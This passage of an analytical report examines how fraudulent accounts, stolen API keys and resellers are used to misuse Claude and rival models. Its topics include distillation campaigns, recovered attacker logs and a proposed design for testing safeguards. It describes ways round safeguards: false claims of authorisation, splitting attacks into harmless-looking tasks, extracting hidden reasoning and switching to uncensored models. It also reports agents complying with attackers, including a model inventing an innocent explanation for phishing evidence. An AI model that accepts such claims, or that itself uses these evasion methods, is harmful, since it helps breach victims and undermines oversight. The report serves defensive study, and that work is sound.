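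Another operation offered fake versions of programs such as Claude Code, and the fakes collected every login on the victim's computer. If the provider noticed the theft and reset the login, the malware sent the thief the new one.

Resellers also recover quickly from bans. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and better resist the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention (ZDR) to hide the traffic's content.

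Anthropic banned all associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relays. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again within weeks, using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The classifier held up better than the ban. It had blocked every exchange connected with the original request, whoever owned the account, so the platform sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. This limited Claude's contribution but did not stop the research, and Claude still helped edit some of the papers.

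### Thousands of accounts for one laboratory

The largest networks of accounts in Anthropic's disclosures served companies that wanted to copy its models' abilities by training on their outputs. This technique, called distillation, is normal when a developer uses its own models' outputs or has permission to use another company's.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They bought access from commercial proxy services, which replaced each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

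Individual prompts were weak evidence of misuse. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of honest customers might also write. The stronger evidence was that hundreds of accounts together sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared network addresses, technical data attached to requests, and the servers that the accounts used. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. The details differed by campaign:

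- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated bursts, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers.
- Technical data from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff.
- The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

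Anthropic next accused operators connected with Alibaba, a larger company, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. It made the allegation in a June 10 letter to two US senators, according to a news story carried by Euronext. The September report raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Most of these took place after the letter, unless Anthropic had missed a lot of traffic in its first count.

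When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. Some of those accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently buying from the same suppliers.

The table shows how little some of these accounts did individually. The last column is calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

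| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Moonshot, a ten-day period | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |

A developer with a coding agent can easily send 30 requests a day, so a limit on requests per account would have caught Alibaba only at its busiest. The real daily number per account was probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic closed some accounts partway through and others may have started late.

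### When the user doesn't know which model is answering

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded requests to Claude from people who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model, showed them Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

These customers had done nothing to get around Anthropic's rules, but their data, including working passwords for a Russian government database and internal documents from a Chinese technology firm, went to an American company. If one of them had asked for malware, Anthropic's evidence would have led to a false account, then to a proxy service and perhaps to Moonshot, but probably not to the person who asked.

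SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought some of its training data from vendors who had recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. Those exchanges did not go through a SenseTime account that Anthropic could suspend. Anthropic also found that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which suggests that its purpose was to collect those models' answers.

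The September report led to an investigation in China. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the country's internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had exposed users' data. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had accused and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither of those two companies had commented publicly.

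### OpenAI, Google and the US government

Other American companies describe similar campaigns. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that somebody had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it write out its reasoning. Google recognised the attempt in real time and reduced what the sender could learn. It attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

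On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

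### What the accused and the sceptics reply

Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment on the June letter. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already called such allegations "groundless" in a statement quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. In July, after American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarises the ministry's further argument that distillation is widespread in both countries. That is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the false accounts.

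Tian Feng, who used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to hold back competitors, which he called a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the matter. Tian's connection to SenseTime is also relevant, since Anthropic accused that company less than three months later.

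Independent researchers raised a better objection. They saw no evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic's September report partly answers this objection by giving dates, the number of accounts and a description of how Moonshot collected the answers. However, outsiders can't check the underlying records, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude. Moonshot could have copied answers and also made real advances.

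For account enforcement, whether the false accounts existed matters more than where Kimi K3's abilities came from. The evidence that they existed is fairly strong, because several companies and three government agencies describe the same pattern, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. The evidence linking each campaign to a named company depends more on Anthropic's own claims.

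Anthropic's terms forbid this use, but US export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026). A provider could therefore close accounts more easily than it could get a government to punish the company behind them.

### Finding exposed keys before thieves do

Criminals search public code for API keys, so defenders do too. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, automatically scans public projects for keys and notifies the companies that issued them. When GitHub finds a Claude key, Anthropic deactivates it, which makes the key useless to a thief without closing the customer's account.

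The protection covers only the places that someone scans. The hacktivist found keys in public containers, and the ShinyHunters operator took them from Android apps. The hacktivist's software tested each key before using it, and the campaign lasted a month, so either nobody deactivated the keys in time or there were enough spares. A company can reduce this risk by keeping keys out of anything it gives to customers, since anyone who downloads an app can get the keys inside it.

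### Noticing unusual use

Anomaly detection compares an account's current behaviour with its past behaviour or that of other accounts. The distillation cases provide the best evidence that it works. Anthropic detected MiniMax's February campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic has since built classifiers for this kind of extraction, and looks for the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning each one separately.

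Detection has not stopped the networks from growing. By Stan's count, the campaigns in the September report add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, about 12 times the February total. Anthropic may have become better at finding them, which would explain some of the increase, but the companies could clearly still get accounts.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's. Owners can make the thief's requests easier to spot by giving each program its own key. If one is stolen, they can cancel it without interrupting their other programs.

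### Limiting what a key can spend or how long it lasts

A spending limit reduces the victim's bill and the amount of computing a thief can use. But a thief who reaches the limit also stops the owner's own programs, an interruption Donenfeld and Vanunu list among the dangers of a stolen key. A thief can also do a lot of harm without adding much to the bill. If a company spends $15,000 a month and sets its limit at $20,000, a thief has $5,000 to use, which could pay for a lot of work on a break-in that takes three hours. Spending limits work best against resellers and distillation, which need large volumes.

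Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. If the key that ShinyHunters used for three weeks had expired after seven days, as Anthropic now requires for keys in its Defense Access tier, the group would have needed to steal another one. Expiry helps most when a key has leaked only once, for example in an old copy of a program.

Replacing a stolen key helps much less if the thief has lasting access to the place where new credentials appear. The malware from the fake AI service kept sending its operators each new login, and the ShinyHunters crews created new credentials in their victims' systems so that they could keep access after a reset. A company that discovers a key was stolen should therefore replace it and also check the machine it was stolen from.

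### Reducing the value of what the accounts obtain

Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude normally shows a summary of its reasoning, and the API returns the full version only as a coded reference that the server can use later. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn these references back into full reasoning. One company tried more than 12,000 requests to reveal the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

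With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning, which had been a common method. Anthropic says it is also adding defences against the reuse of references.

Fable's cybersecurity safeguards provide some evidence that content controls can work where account controls don't. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking exercises, but the safeguards made the results so poor that it gave up. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu's was the only case in the September report that involved a Fable or Mythos model.

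### Sharing warnings between providers

A provider that acts alone can push an attacker towards a competitor, as Zhipu's switch shows. If providers share a banned network's addresses, payment details and habits, the next provider it turns to already has some information to help identify it. Anthropic shares such information with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities.

Sharing information between providers has clearly worked at least once. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who kept returning to its service after bans. Anthropic investigated and found a Claude account producing batches of 50 political posts, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. It removed the account and the organisation behind it.

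Competition law may limit what AI providers can tell each other. Anthropic has asked the US government to clarify what providers may share about distillation, according to Noqta. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because an innocent customer whose stolen key appears on one provider's list could lose access to several services at once. Providers can reduce this risk by marking such keys as stolen, so that other providers look for the thief and warn the owner.

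## What recovered attacker logs show

Providers can report only the misuse they detect, so attackers' own records are a useful check on providers' reports. When an attacker leaves a coding agent's local transcripts exposed, researchers can see what the model refused and what it did. Three groups of security researchers published findings from such records in 2026.

### One attacker and more than 1,000 sessions

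In June 2026, a friend of the research group OALABS found that an intruder was using their server to attack other organisations. The friend copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the server. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the folder held complete installations of Claude Code and Codex, more than 1,000 agent sessions, and files from breaches of at least 14 companies.

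The intruder's Claude Code installation had belonged to a software developer who used it mainly to design websites. An attacker broke into the developer's server on February 2 and copied the entire server to another hosting company on February 16. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the folder also contained compressed archives of other people's Claude installations, so the intruder probably made a habit of taking them.

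Claude carried out most of the attack. The attacker typed instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit known flaws, and collected passwords and data. The attacker called all of this an authorised test.

OALABS identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a security blogger's commentary on the case, also names Opus 4.5. Both models were at least a generation old by June.

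The logs record nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, which occurred in at most ten sessions, fewer than 1% of the total. This count omits some of the refusals that the models wrote as ordinary replies. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes Codex refusing to scan live targets without authorisation, to navigate the dark web and to print an API key. Codex logged only one violation, so the count misses at least two of those refusals. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* adds that Codex refused direct hacking tasks more often than Claude did.

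The session count is also rough, because the folder included sessions from the developer's own projects and it isn't clear how many of those were counted.

Most of the logged blocks came late, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. Help Net Security reports that the attacker still got a list of strategies, including extortion and selling access. The logs contain no confirmation that any of these strategies earned money.

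OALABS's researchers ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs. The attacker ran into only nine, but the researchers may have used a newer model with stricter filters, and they had no reason to disguise their work.

One of the researchers, a professional reverse engineer, also thinks stricter blocks on security testing would mainly hurt honest testers. This is a good argument against blocking scanning and exploit code, which attackers and honest testers both need. It is a weaker argument against blocking ransom estimates, which penetration testers rarely need, so a provider could block those with little harm to defenders.

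### Talos's collection

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, studied a broader collection in August 2026. The collection included prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, along with instruction files, tools and stolen data that attackers had stored with them. Talos senior technical leader Nick Biasini said the attackers had accidentally exposed the files, according to the Axios article *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

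Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers said they owned the target or had permission to test it, and the model usually accepted this without an elaborate jailbreak. Others split an attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided its work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign of a refusal.

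In other cases the models did refuse, with mixed results. One person asked for a tool to send floods of traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network, and the model built it. When later requests revealed that the person already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, the model began to object and kept objecting. By then the person had a working tool, but the refusals made it harder to repair and improve.

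A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model's refusal delayed the attacker, who then switched to an "uncensored" model (one without trained refusals) that did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users and prepared to withdraw money.

A third case shows how an unsupported claim can reverse a model's judgement. An operator planned to send "account update" emails to millions of old addresses, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then said the addresses belonged to former users of a service the operator ran. The model accepted this and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. Talos found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the service had harvested people's address books.

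The same person could get different answers to similar requests. In 64 sessions with a Brazilian operator, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, a remark such as "my own server" was enough for it to start guessing passwords.

Talos often couldn't tell whether a user was a criminal, so its finding isn't a failure rate. One of the most productive users seemed to be a legitimate researcher working under a private contract with clear limits, and the model was right to help. Talos also doesn't say which model was involved in most cases, so its collection can't show that one provider's safeguards are better than another's.

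### Gambit's cases, refusals and bans

The cybersecurity company Gambit Security investigated several attacks in 2026. In the first, a hacker used Claude against Mexican government agencies, including the tax authority and the electoral institute. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Claude warned the hacker about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* says that the hacker posed as a bug bounty researcher, and that Claude at first refused requests such as deleting logs. It also says that the attack exposed about 195 million personal records.

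Anthropic said that Claude still refused some demands after the attack began, and that it banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's findings. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned the hacker's accounts. OpenAI said its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules, but ThaiCERT reports that GPT-4.1 helped analyse the stolen data. Both statements can be true if the hacker presented the analysis as ordinary data work.

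The bans came after the theft. Anthropic's also followed an outside tip, which suggests its own monitoring had missed the attack or had not yet led to action.

In another case, the ransomware group Aur0ra used Claude through the code editor Cursor. Gambit examined 28 publicly accessible chat sessions, according to *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*. OODA Loop's *ransomware operator ran cursor agent inside ten victim networks* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also explains that reported victim counts differ because the agent ran in ten networks, while Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches. Satter (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms*, reported that one victim was a Belgian chemical company.

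Aur0ra also falsely claimed permission by telling the agent that the attacks were a test, according to Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026). Its members had usually broken in already and gave the agent stolen credentials, as Markovic (2026) describes in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*. Most of the agent's commands failed at first, and some never worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. The model's mistakes may have hindered Aur0ra more than its refusals did.

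Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that Gambit also found a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code while breaking into six organisations, including an Australian energy utility, in late June.

### Why the refusals came late

In several of these cases, the model refused only once the user's purpose was obvious. A user who asks what a victim would pay to keep its data private can't easily claim to be testing security, but by then the user already has the data.

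A late refusal can still protect the next victim if the provider acts on it. If someone at Anthropic had reviewed the OALABS attacker's first request for a ransom estimate, they could have suspended the login before some of the later breaches. But the attacker had other stolen installations to switch to, so one suspension might have gained little time. The recovered files came from the attacker's side, so they can't show whether Anthropic reviewed anything.

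### What the logs say about settings

OALABS, Talos and Gambit describe no case where a retention, telemetry or routing setting changed whether a provider's safeguard worked. The attackers succeeded mainly because of what they told the model and, in some cases, whose account they used.

They did change other things on their own side.

| What the attacker changed | Case | Likely effect on safeguards |
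|---|---|---|
| Saved a false claim of permission in the agent's memory | A Russian-speaking fraudster | The model received the claim in every session, as if the user had typed it again |
| Approved 121 kinds of command in advance | A French-speaking credential thief | The client stopped asking before it ran them; the provider's checks did not change |
| Used Cursor instead of Claude Code | Aur0ra | Claude still received the prompts, but through another company's product |
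| Moved a stolen installation between servers | The OALABS attacker | The requests probably still came under the developer's login |
| Switched to an uncensored model | The Telegram attacker | The first model's refusals no longer applied |

The saved claim is the closest a client setting comes to defeating a refusal. But it worked as part of the prompt, so the attacker could have achieved the same effect by typing the claim each time.

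The stolen installation is more informative about accounts. The copied folders, which the attacker moved to several servers, included login tokens, according to HEAL Security. If the tokens kept working, changing hosting companies was not enough to make Anthropic block them. That would be understandable, since developers often move their own work between servers. Axios reports that some of the attackers Talos studied also seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts, which the trade in stolen keys makes easy.

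The recovered logs include no case involving retention or telemetry settings, but that is weak evidence that those settings don't matter. Zero data retention mostly affects what a provider can investigate later, and a transcript on the attacker's machine doesn't record that investigation. It also can't show whether the provider linked two accounts. A log might show that a login stopped working, but it seldom shows why.

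Client settings also affect which attackers researchers can study. An attacker who turns off Claude Code's local transcripts leaves much less to recover, so the published cases overrepresent people who didn't know about that setting or didn't bother to change it. The attacker in the OALABS case even asked Claude to edit a résumé containing the attacker's full name.

flyingpenguin argues that restrictions on hosted models push attackers towards models on their own hardware, which leave no logs. That is only partly right. The provider does lose its records, but it is the agent program that writes the local transcript, whatever model it uses. Talos recovered an operational diary from the agent that ran on an uncensored model.

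### Older models and newer ones

Only one case in Anthropic's September threat report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case concerned distillation. This suggests a large difference between Anthropic's models.

The recovered logs fit this pattern but add little support for it. The OALABS attacker used Opus 4.5 and Aur0ra used Sonnet 4.5. Gambit's dated attacks happened either before Fable 5 launched on June 9 or in late June, when Anthropic had taken it offline, so those attackers could not have chosen it.

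Fable 5 was available for only about 65 of the 274 days that Anthropic's report covers, or roughly a quarter. Suppose its safeguards had no effect at all, and that while it was available, attackers used it for 10% of their work. It would then account for about 2.5% of cases over the whole period. The chance that none of 20 cases would involve it is:

0.975²⁰ ≈ 60%

The 10% and the 20 cases are illustrative. With numbers like these, finding no cyberattacks on Fable would be the most likely result even if its safeguards did nothing.

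Attackers may also have avoided Fable for reasons unrelated to safeguards. A thief can use only the models available to the stolen account. An attacker whose tools and prompts already work with Opus may see no need to switch, especially if the older model costs less.

Anthropic's report is selective as well. It presents notable cases, which Anthropic says are not typical of misuse. It can't include attacks that Anthropic didn't notice, so it would omit any attack on Fable that somebody successfully disguised as harmless work.

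Anthropic's cases include careful attackers whom researchers relying on exposed logs would be less likely to find. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations connected mainly with Ukraine and European defence. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any that the products recognised. The provider's records can show an operation like this even if it leaves no exposed folder, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

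A better reason to expect Fable to resist the methods in these logs is that its classifiers block exploit writing whatever permission the user claims. The OALABS attacker used a model older than Opus 4.6, and even Opus 4.6 launched without such blocks. Splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks might still work on Fable, but the logs contain no test of that.

flyingpenguin takes the OALABS case as proof that restricting the newest models is the wrong policy, since a novice needed only an old one. The case does show that an old model is enough to exploit known flaws in poorly defended systems. It doesn't show how much more a stronger model could do against a well-defended target, and that is the risk the restrictions on Fable and Mythos address.

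### How to test one setting at a time

A controlled test could answer questions that can't be answered from the logs. A research group would need the provider's written consent, accounts created for the test, and targets that the group owns. Without consent, the test could break the provider's usage policy, and bans would end it early.

The testers would start from a baseline of standard 30-day retention, telemetry on, the official client, a direct connection and an established account. They would then change one setting at a time, send the same prompts, and restore the setting before changing another. Each setting has a complication that could make the comparison unreliable.

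| Setting | Test condition | What the testers must keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Zero data retention | The model, and the customer's other permissions |
| Telemetry | All opt-outs on | The permission mode, because opting out also stops Claude Code from fetching remote switches |
| Client program | A plain API program | The system prompt and tools, which each client normally supplies itself |
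| Network route | A VPN, then a company gateway | The text of the prompt, which a gateway can edit |
| Account | A new account | Payment method, identity checks and special approvals |

The prompts should include ordinary coding questions, borderline security work on the group's own test systems, and harmless marker phrases that the provider has agreed to treat as violations. These phrases let the testers trigger a safeguard without asking for anything dangerous. The testers should send each prompt under the baseline and the changed setting within minutes, in random order, because a provider can retrain a classifier at any time. They should also use the same model version throughout and repeat each prompt, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

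Researchers would have to record classifier blocks, trained refusals in the model's own words, handovers to a weaker model, warnings and suspensions separately. A single count can be misleading, as OALABS's ten violations show. Classifier blocks and trained refusals look alike in the API, so researchers would need the provider's own records to tell them apart.

The number of prompts depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard approximation is:

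n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the block rates under the two settings, and n is the number of prompts needed under each setting. To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, the testers would need about 430 different prompts per setting. Repeats of one prompt wouldn't count as separate prompts because their results are related. Sending the same prompts under both settings would probably reduce the number needed.

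Cross-request monitoring needs a different test because it covers a series of requests. Each test account would follow a script over several weeks, such as asking parts of a prohibited question in separate sessions. If the provider detected 90% of these accounts with standard retention and 60% with zero data retention, the test would need about 30 accounts per setting, by the same formula. The provider's investigators shouldn't know which accounts belong to the test, or they might look harder than usual. A separate team at the provider would keep the list and reverse any bans.

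The group could test whether the provider restricts the right person by putting 50 simulated users behind one gateway and having one of them break the rules. It would do this once with a code for each user and once without, and record whether the provider restricted that user, the whole organisation or nobody. It could then repeat the test with a simulated theft, in which a second team uses one of the group's own keys from another network while normal work continues. The time between the first misuse and the suspension would matter as much as the detection rate, because the attackers in these cases worked quickly.

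Changing one setting at a time would miss the effects of combinations. For example, zero data retention might matter little on an established account but make it hard to link a new account to a banned one. A final round should combine the settings that attackers are most likely to use together, such as a new account, a VPN and a modified client. The group could publish overall rates for each setting and give the provider the prompts that got through, which would inform customers without helping attackers.
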